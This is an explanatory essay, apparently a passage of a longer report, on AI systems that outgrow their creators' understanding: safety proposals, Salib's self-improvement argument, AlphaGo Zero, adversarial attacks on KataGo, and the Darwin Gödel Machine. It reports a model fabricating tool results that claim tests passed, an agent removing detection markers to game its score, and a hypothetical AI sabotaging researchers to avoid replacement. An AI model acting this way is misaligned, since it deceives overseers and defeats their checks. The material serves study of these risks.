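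Ordinary testing has similar limits. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 299 correct answers in a row, on the kind of questions she will rely on it to answer. If the questions concern a kind of storm that comes once a decade, the test will take about 3,000 years.

Asking the system to explain itself may not help either. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. If doctors ask why, the answer depends on how the protein folds, which they may not be able to check. Similarly, the full explanation for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

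If the designers required every plan to be understandable, the system would select plans partly for their effect on the reader. In another participant's example, a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself. His death eliminates the disease at no cost, so the plan counts as a success.

These examples show that a plan can be unsafe even when its explanation satisfies the reader, but people often don't need an explanation. Chemists can synthesise the protein and test it on cells, and doctors can then run a clinical trial. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. The argument is strongest when the test would be dangerous, or when the system could behave differently after the test.

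Whether to accept an opaque system depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose an opaque controller would average 6.6 if it had the right goal and 3.6 if it was protecting the gauge instead, while a controller that the engineers fully understand averages 4. The opaque one is the better choice if the engineers are more than about 13% sure that its goal is right. If the wrong goal would lead to an average of −50, they would need to be more than about 95% sure. People who expect mistakes to be limited and correctable can therefore accept systems that would be reckless if one mistake could be permanent.

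### Questions whose answers nobody can check

A controller also needs judgments that no instrument can provide, such as how many lost harvests would be as bad as one flooded house. If its creators haven't made these judgments, they might hope that a more intelligent machine will.

Yudkowsky rejected this proposal in 2012. He thought it very unlikely, though he didn't claim it was impossible, that people could know a program would correctly answer a philosophical problem they had no idea how to solve. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, unlike problems that are hard only because they need a lot of calculation. If we had the procedure, we could probably find the answer ourselves with little computing power. He compared the proposal to a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem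 of free will.

Deep Blue played chess better than its programmers, who couldn't predict its moves. But they knew what winning meant, and they understood why searching ahead and evaluating positions would help. They could understand the method without knowing the right move themselves. A program for settling ethics or decision theory would have no goal as clearly defined as checkmate.

Wei Dai would rather let the AI work out its own decision theory, because any theory that people devise may have flaws. He therefore thinks it may be dangerous to use superhuman computing power for anything except philosophy until that philosophical work recommends something else.

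But Dai doesn't think people know how to build a machine that does philosophy well. He says that reaching a good future for humanity seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. The breakthrough would have to reveal the right way to think about values, convincingly enough that everyone came to agree. He adds that moral opinions are partly a competition for status, which people are reluctant to admit because admitting it lowers their own status. Elsewhere, Dai calls for more philosophers to work on problems relevant to AI safety, if only to make those problems clear to AI researchers and people in government.

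Yudkowsky and Dai agree that nobody can yet specify the procedure. Yudkowsky wants people to solve the particular problems before building the machine, while Dai thinks they should look for a reliable method and let the machine apply it. Yudkowsky's objection is more persuasive about whether people could check such a machine's answers than about whether they could build it. As he acknowledges, human philosophers make some progress without an explicit procedure, and a machine might learn to do the same from their work. But if two such machines studied the same books and recommended different decision theories, their makers would have no experiment to show which was right.

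If the machine doesn't set the relative value of houses and harvests, however, the engineers will have to, and a confined controller will keep any mistake they make.

### Optimising only over models that people can inspect

People might get much of the benefit of powerful AI without giving up their understanding of it. The online post *Using computers to find a cure* describes how this could work for cancer. It starts with a powerful optimisation algorithm that takes a formal description of a process and finds the settings that give the highest output. The algorithm has no goals and can't do anything with the instruction "cure cancer".

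The researchers build a simplified biochemical model of human cells, then write a formula for the score, such as the fraction of cancer cells a treatment disrupts multiplied by the fraction of healthy cells it leaves alone. The settings are the chemicals added to the model. A chemical that disrupts 90% of the cancer cells and spares 95% of the healthy ones scores 0.855. One that kills all the cells scores 1 × 0 = 0, so this formula does not reward the algorithm for proposing a treatment that kills the patient.

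The researchers could also use the algorithm to build the model but accept only models that people can inspect, such as those with a spatial layout that a computer can draw. By the earlier definition, this system is confined, although by a rule about what people can see rather than by a fixed list of variables.

Some readers doubted that it would find a cure. One argued that nobody has a good idea for curing cancer yet, so the task isn't just to choose the best of several known ideas. A search through too narrow a set of treatments would miss the cure, and a search through too wide a set would never finish. The post's author replied that finding hypotheses that fit the data is also an optimisation problem. Evolution, a messy optimiser, has given whales a far lower rate of cancer per cell than humans have.

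Wei Dai asked whether an AI could achieve complicated goals in the real world this way, such as delivering a cure to everyone who needs it. The author thought so, but wanted people to proceed in stages. They would first improve the optimiser, which needs no model of the world or of itself, then build a model of the world, and only then define a goal. They would run the optimiser on the model and inspect the results as they went. Running a trial inside a model is easy, but acting on the results takes much more work, so designers would have many chances to notice a mistake.

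Dai then asked whether everyone with access to such an optimiser would be this careful. The author had compared it to a lathe, which can kill a careless operator. Dai objected that the optimiser, unlike a lathe, could take over the world, by economic competition if not by violence. The author answered that avoiding the dangerous designs wouldn't take much care, because they were also absurdly impractical.

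In the same discussion, the author applied this attitude to an imaginary machine from one of Yudkowsky's essays. The machine resets time until some condition holds, and someone uses it to get his mother out of a building by specifying her distance from its centre. An explosion that threw her clear would satisfy the condition. The author would instead have the machine reset time until the user presses a button to say he is satisfied. Since a stroke might also make him press it, the user promises to press it too if a die comes up six several times in a row. Six sixes in a row have a probability of 1 in 46,656, so they will usually come up before any disaster that is much less likely. This neatly limits how hard the system optimises, but it doesn't protect against disasters that are more likely than the sixes.

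Dai's most important question was whether the author assumed that nobody would be tempted to build AIs that make their own models and act on them in a continuous loop, or that such AIs would never compete with ones whose models people could inspect.

The author expected such AIs to arrive late and to add no new ability to solve problems, because optimisers and model-builders would do their thinking, and people would already be using those as tools. The author compared the arrival of such an AI to the birth of a perfectly selfish child of average intelligence in a society of experts. Inspectable models also don't have to be handmade, since people can look inside any good simulation of physics by placing an imaginary camera in it.

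The camera works well in the gauge example. If the engineers simulate the controller's plan and point the camera at the town, they will see water in the streets. The camera is less useful for a neural network that predicts floods without simulating a landscape, because there is nowhere to put it.

The answer about competition is weaker. Even with an equally good optimiser, a system is slower if it must wait for a person to inspect each plan. If the reservoir engineers need an hour to study a proposal and a flood is ten minutes away, the inspectable controller is useless unless they have approved its response in advance. Yudkowsky gave similar examples of software that acts without human approval, such as trading programs and the systems that stop a car from skidding. Dai was right to expect the temptation, because developers have since built language models that carry out long computing tasks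 with little supervision.

### Education instead of design

Pei Wang doubts that any design could guarantee safety, however well people understood it. He told Muehlhauser that designers can no more ensure a safe AI than parents can ensure that their baby will never become a criminal. He thought safe AI would come mainly from education. Because an adaptive system's goals develop with experience, he argued, people should control that experience, especially early on.

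Wang doesn't expect education to guarantee safety either. Nobody can fully control what a system experiences, and people don't agree on what they want it to value. Even a system with ideal goals can cause harm through ignorance when it meets something new. Designers might get a guarantee by fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources, but Wang thinks the system would then no longer be intelligent. He thinks people will learn most of what they need to know about educating AIs by raising "baby AGIs".

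A reader of the dialogue objected that this was an argument against building such a system at all. Children often grow up to be awful people, even though they have familiar drives and physical limits, which an AI would lack. The reader thought Wang had given a good reason not to fund research on safe design, but no reason to continue research that makes AI more capable.

Another reader answered that children on average grow up to be average people, not conquerors, and that an AI would only have to be as good as they are. This raised the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The reply was that society doesn't fear its most intelligent members or refuse to educate them. But even the cleverest people depend on others and can't copy themselves, so their good record is limited evidence about a machine that could copy itself. Another reader pointed out that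 people could control an AI's upbringing far more completely than a child's.

That last point suggests an advantage of educating software. Its teachers can save a copy at every stage, return to an earlier one if something goes wrong, test the same pupil thousands of times, discard the failures and copy the best pupil. But if that pupil has a flaw that the tests didn't reveal, every copy will have it, so a million copies are much riskier than a million separately educated people whose faults differ. Education also depends on teachers who can judge the pupil's answers, and as the system's abilities increase, its teachers will have the same difficulty as the engineers with their reporter.

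Muehlhauser argued that safety research could begin before there was an AI system to educate, for example by working out what people value. He also asked whether Wang would favour research on making bird flu deadlier, on the grounds that more research of every kind leads to safety. Wang thought nobody yet had strong enough evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

### Proposals in between

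In 2012, Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool. It would work out which action best fit the user's request, then display the plan and its predicted consequences instead of carrying it out, as a navigation program displays a route. People could study the plan and ignore it if they wished.

Yudkowsky replied that the tool would contain most of the difficult parts of an agent. It would need to understand the request, model the world, search an enormous number of plans and explain the result. He also doubted that it could stay simple. Mathematicians took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in at most 20. They succeeded by writing software that used better methods than their own brains could. To surpass human researchers, a tool would also have to invent methods and write programs, so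 it might begin to outgrow its creators' understanding even if it never acted on its own.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be non-agentic, meaning it would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In the reservoir example, it would put the chance of a flood in a warm spring at 0.2, and the engineers would decide what to do. It would gain nothing by fooling the gauge, because no score would depend on the gauge. But the engineers would still need to know whether its word "flood" referred to the gauge or the town. Someone could also turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that query it for the predicted result of every available act and then carry out the best one. The proposal therefore also depends on controlling how people use the system.

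Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want a mathematical guarantee that a system's actions will meet a safety specification, according to an explicit model of the world. People could then rely on a plan they couldn't have found themselves, as long as they could trust the program that checked the proof. But the guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose the specification forbids any act with more than a 15% chance of causing a flood. In a model that omits temperature, holding the water has a 10% chance of causing one, so it is allowed. In a warm spring the real chance is 20%, so the controller breaks the rule even though the proof contains no mistake. A specification that covers only the gauge would also allow the diversion.

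Yudkowsky thinks it is necessary to prove that an AI's goals will stay the same when it modifies itself, but that most of the safety comes from proving the right thing. Most goals that look reasonable at first would be disastrous if an AI preserved them perfectly.

Eric Drexler proposes providing AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than as a single general agent. One service could forecast the weather, another could propose settings for the gates, and a third could estimate the damage. The engineers could trace mistakes more easily by examining what passed between the services, and they could replace one service without rebuilding the rest. However, a collection can behave in ways that nobody designed into its parts, as companies and governments sometimes do, and inspecting what passes between the services takes time.

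All these proposals keep some part of the system understandable to people, whether the specification, the predictions or the connections between services. They could let people use discoveries they couldn't have made themselves. But none of them yet answers Dai's question about competition, because a developer who leaves out the slow or restrictive part may get a more useful product.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

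Salib, a law professor, thinks a capable AI would hesitate to improve itself for the same reasons that people should hesitate to build something more capable than themselves. An AI that creates a more powerful successor faces the same problem that human creators face, which is ensuring that the successor shares its goals. Salib says that words such as "fear" can be metaphors, because the argument needs only an AI that acts as if it had these reasons.

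He imagines an AI that makes paperclips. If it builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, the new AI may dismantle its creator's hardware for the metal. Copying the first AI's goal into the new one may not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two are competitors. The first AI could avoid this by giving both credit from the same source, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate AI.

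Even then, training might give the successor different goals, because AIs don't always learn to pursue what earns them reward. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. When the experimenters gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. The paperclip AI might similarly have come to value bending wire, and its successor, discovering that casting is faster, might come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips but fail by the standard of the AI that built it.

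Whether an AI stops for this reason depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and give a successor the goals it wants (which Salib calls alignment).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
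| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to be able to recognize the danger of improving AI before they can do it, and to be able to do it before they can solve alignment, because he thinks each ability requires most of what the previous one does. Most people can understand the danger, but only a few can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. If alignment turned out to be easier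 than improvement, that would be good news, because people would probably solve it soon.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater intelligence, but that they will fix only what they regard as flaws. An AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a calculation of what new information is worth. An AI that follows CDT might likewise replace itself with Son-of-CDT and count that as a complete repair. Any decent goals that engineers had managed to instil could disappear when the AI examined itself and decided it preferred others.

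The disagreement depends partly on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose an AI values its present situation at 1, a more capable successor with the same goals at 10, and a successor with different goals at 0. It should build the successor if it is more than 10% sure of getting the goals right. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that its developers will soon replace it with something that doesn't share its goals. Staying as it is would then be worth 0.2, and it should build the successor if it is more than 2% sure of getting the goals right. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct the development of better ones, but it could equally be a reason for AIs to hurry to build successors.

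Salib's order of abilities is also open to question. He argues that an AI must understand its own goals before it can deliberately improve itself, but the cancer post predicted that an optimiser would improve without any model of itself. Salib acknowledges that people could use such narrow tools to improve AI, and considers them a serious danger, but excludes them from his definition of self-improvement. People could also build more capable systems themselves, whatever the existing ones would prefer. Language models can explain the danger, but that is poor evidence that they would act on it, given how little their stated preferences affected the quality of their work in the experiments described earlier.

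An AI could sometimes avoid the problem by running the same program on faster hardware. Salib regards this as relatively safe, partly because people would probably notice an AI building a chip factory. But he warns that greater speed alone might change an AI's priorities, since a mind running thousands of times faster would find different things worth doing.

Salib considers whether AIs that all preferred to stop improving themselves could resist the pressure of an arms race. They might cooperate more easily than people do, because they could show each other their code or infer what an identical copy would do, and because there might be very few of them at first. To stop people from building a more capable rival, they could corrupt researchers' data, add errors to their programs or damage their hardware. This would hold back dangerous progress, but the AI's creators would already have lost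 control of it and might not know why their experiments kept failing.

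## Experiments with systems that learn past human knowledge or rewrite themselves

Many arguments about letting a system outgrow its creators' model rely on thought experiments. But researchers have also built programs that went beyond human knowledge or rewrote their own code, and measured the results. The best-known successes, which Silver and Sutton cite, came in board games.

### AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors

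In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Its neural networks had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. DeepMind's later program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings and improves by repeating three steps:

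1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions they lead to.
2. This search usually finds better moves than the network suggested at first. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search preferred, and so that it predicts the winner more accurately.
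3. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far, and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. A network that was no better would pass this test about 2% of the time.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. This result is a poor test of what human knowledge contributes, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo rating points. A 1,200-point lead means winning about 99.9% of games, so the new design alone might have produced a very one-sided match.

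Two other comparisons are more informative. The researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts, and it correctly predicted 60.4% of their moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training.

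Human examples therefore limited the program that only imitated them. Master also started from human games, but it went far beyond human ability because it then learned from the results of games it played itself. The 89–11 score suggests that starting without human games was better still. However, Master's hand-designed features may also have held it back, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

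AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", a simple pattern of repeated threats to capture that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the scoring method and the symmetries of the board. These are a complete and correct model of the game, so the program never faced the reservoir controller's problem of a missing variable. It outgrew its creators' knowledge of how to play well without needing to outgrow their model of the game.

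### Weak opponents that beat strong programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, also learned by playing against itself, though with a few input features designed by people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but couldn't see the network's weights.

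The first attacker led KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo would pass while the attacker was ahead under computer Go's scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing couldn't affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

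They trained a second attacker against this repaired version. The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97% of its games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human player. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

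This attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges rings of stones. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. It chooses moves by searching ahead and estimating its chance of winning, so it has something close to a decision-theoretic core. As with the first reservoir program, the rule of choice works properly but the estimates are wrong.

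The result also bears on the argument that developers will select advanced systems that nobody can exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Such a flaw is easy to miss in ordinary games. If it affects one ordinary game in 10,000, someone who watches 1,000 games has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but an opponent that plays to trigger it can do so in almost every game.

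People could understand the weakness once they had seen it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always let a human professional win. Other people have used the same method to beat several more leading Go programs.

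### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which an attack on a ring was already under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began to win again with a slight variation of the same method. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others.

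| Version of KataGo | Steps of search per move | Attack | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | Ring | 97% |
| With practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring, after more training | 47% |
| With more practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring, after more training | 65% |
| With more practice, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| With practice against both of these attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
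| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% |

The new "gift" attack led KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing.

In the last row of the table, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won 81% of its games. Humans find the different attackers' rings much alike and equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

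The third repair replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. Attacks with rings beat this program too, so the original type of network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way.

If they are right, learning independently of people can create flaws that people don't have. But these experiments didn't include a similar program trained on human games, so they don't show that human games would have prevented the problem. The repairs did increase the training attackers needed to beat KataGo, at least when it searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought that with much more practice of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take an impractical amount of computation.

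A human teacher can explain the danger to a novice in a few sentences. KataGo's training had no way to use such an explanation, so its developers had to convey the idea through examples, which didn't cover enough cases.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go experts understood a weakness that a program had discovered. Whether people can also learn a program's strengths matters more to the second dispute, because creators who can learn what their system discovers need not fall behind it.

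In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess. They looked for concepts in the activity of its neural network, representing each one as a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the network's internal quantities. They focused mainly on patterns that accompanied plans lasting several moves.

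The researchers first tested the method on concepts that chess players already have names for. When they strengthened the pattern for one of these concepts inside the network, AlphaZero got better at puzzles that required it. The research on language models' utilities lacked this kind of evidence.

The researchers then looked for new concepts and kept only those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. A concept also had to be teachable, which they tested by checking whether another AI system could learn it from examples and use it.

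Four grandmasters took part in the final experiment, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages in the paper correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

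| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. The sample is very small, and there was no comparison group because every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from easier puzzles in the final stage, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. But the players may have learned more than their scores suggest, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

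The players' comments suggest that some of them understood the reasons for the moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn near its king. Players normally avoid such a push because it exposes the king, but here it gained space and opened the position when the opponent was badly placed. The grandmaster given this puzzle missed the idea. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, he explained what the preparatory move achieved and called the pawn advance "not natural". He found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and later in two of the four new ones.

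Another concept involved playing for space with fewer pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before any teaching but missed its move in a new one afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players prioritize rules such as getting the king to safety, while AlphaZero does not.

The experiment suggests that a system can discover things its creators don't know and still explain some of them. Such a system could remain confined in the sense used earlier, like the reservoir program that proposes snow depth as a new variable. But the researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world. If learning a concept takes that much expertise, most overseers will have to rely on the few people who have it.

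### The Gödel machine's demand for proof

AlphaGo Zero improved its network, but the human-written program that trained it stayed the same. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more radical design, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

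The machine therefore uses decision theory to judge every change. It could replace its whole method of choosing actions, but only if the replacement met its present standard of expected utility. The assumptions behind each proof also limit the guarantee. If it assumed the wrong flood probability, the reservoir program could validly prove that a patch it needed would make things worse.

Nobody has made such a machine practical. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes the approach as a search through all possible programs up to a certain size for one that provably improves on the current one. This search takes far too much computation. Most useful changes to software also can't be proven to be improvements. For example, giving a programming assistant a tool for running tests seems helpful, but it might confuse an assistant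 that works differently.

Yampolskiy contrasts this with a system that works more like an engineer, building a possible replacement for itself and testing it. He wrote in 2015 that no working software could yet improve itself recursively, meaning that it improves its own ability to improve. Ordinary self-improvement soon runs out of easy gains. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds.

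### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It modifies coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The system can change the code that gives the model its tools and organises its work, but not the model itself.

It starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. It then repeats this cycle:

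1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The language model examines records of how the parent performed on past programming tasks, and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task, and edits a copy of its own code to add the feature. The edited copy is a new agent.
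4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two sets of tasks, the most promising agents go on to attempt 140 more, for a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit software, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The system keeps lower-scoring agents because their descendants may score higher. In one experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. In principle, a Gödel machine could also accept a change that made it worse at first, but it would have to prove in advance that the change would lead to better results later.

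### What the changes achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the cycle 80 times on each of two sets of tasks: SWE-bench, which contains real problems in Python software, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the experiment, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some drop on the full set is to be expected, since the agent that scores highest among many on 50 tasks probably owes part of its score to luck.

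The changes resembled those a human programmer might make. The agents became able to view part of a file and to replace specific text instead of the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best. A human engineer could read any of these changes, so the system's creators could still understand it after it had moved beyond their original design.

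The researchers tested whether the improvements worked elsewhere by giving the original agent and the best new agent different language models or different tasks.

| Test | Original agent | Best new agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

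Most of these gains are too large to come from tricks that work only on the original tasks. The last gain is much smaller, so what the agents learned on Polyglot seems to have been less general.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running another version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. The early agents improved, but progress soon slowed. This is evidence that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents, at least for a while. In Yudkowsky's terms, the self-improving version lies between weak and strong self-improvement, because part of the improver changes while the language model that does most of the reasoning stays fixed.

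No one knows whether progress would speed up or fade over a longer run. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive. The best agent roughly matched the best openly available, human-designed agent with an independently checked score, but fell short of the best commercial agents.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a further experiment, the system raised its score by disabling the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, sometimes made up a record of using a tool when it had a lot of text to deal with. For example, it would write that a set of tests had all passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this fault.

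Imaginary tool use could be detected automatically because the agents' code added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model must have been imitating a record. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, 1 for avoiding imaginary tool use and 1 more for actually using tools whenever it called the model.

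The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code. They had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code.

After 150 cycles, one agent averaged a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had learned to detect imaginary tool use and then to remove some of it. Another agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers the checker looked for, so the model could still invent results without being detected.

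This resembles the reservoir controller that sends floodwater around the gauge, but it happened in a real program. Requiring a proof of benefit before each change might not have prevented it. A Gödel machine whose utility was the checker's score could in principle prove that removing the markers would increase its utility, and would then remove them.

The researchers could see what had gone wrong because the system keeps a record of every change, and the code that removed the markers was only a few lines long. The problem would have been much harder to diagnose if the system had changed the internal settings of a neural network. The researchers also ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

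### Later systems

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. Zhang and colleagues left making these rules editable for future work, warning that it could require exponentially more computation. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also modify the procedure it uses to make modifications, and has improved performance in more than one field. An editable procedure still needs some score to show whether an edit has helped.

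Others have changed how a system chooses which agents to develop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which assesses an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks but its descendants never do better than 46%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants reach 55%. Choosing by descendants would favour B, although A's own score is higher. This method is closer to the original Gödel machine, which was meant to account for the long-term consequences of a change. But the system can only estimate an agent's long-term value from descendants already produced and tested.

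The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds of testing. This could let an agent adapt to a problem its designers hadn't foreseen, but it leaves less opportunity to examine a change before the agent uses it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) takes another approach, in which agents share their experience.

### Perfect simulators and agreed scores

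AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in its first three days because a computer that knows the rules of Go can simulate the game perfectly. A reservoir controller can be tested on only one real spring a year, so testing a new version over 400 springs, as each new version of AlphaGo Zero was tested over 400 games, would take 400 years.

The engineers could simulate the valley instead, but the simulator would be built on their own model of it. If that model leaves out temperature, the controller will learn to hold the water every year, even from five million simulated springs. The controller would need data from the real valley to find out about temperature.

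Programming is an intermediate case. A computer can run a program's tests in minutes, but people have to write them and may leave out things they care about. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, each generation of a self-improving system could drift further from what people want, while its code becomes harder to understand.

People don't agree on how to score some of the questions in these disputes. Suppose researchers ran a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine on Newcomb's problem and scored each agent by the money it collected. The system would come to favour agents that take only one box. A defender of CDT would object that money was the wrong measure. Running the system longer wouldn't answer this objection, because the researchers took a side when they chose the score.

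## What has been observed in the laboratories' own systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the software around a language model but left the model unchanged. Companies that develop language models now use their current models to help build the next ones, under human direction. This process resembles a self-improving system in which people still do part of the improving.

Outsiders can't easily tell how large that part is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks measure what models can do, but that finding out how much models speed up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

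### How much of the work Claude leads

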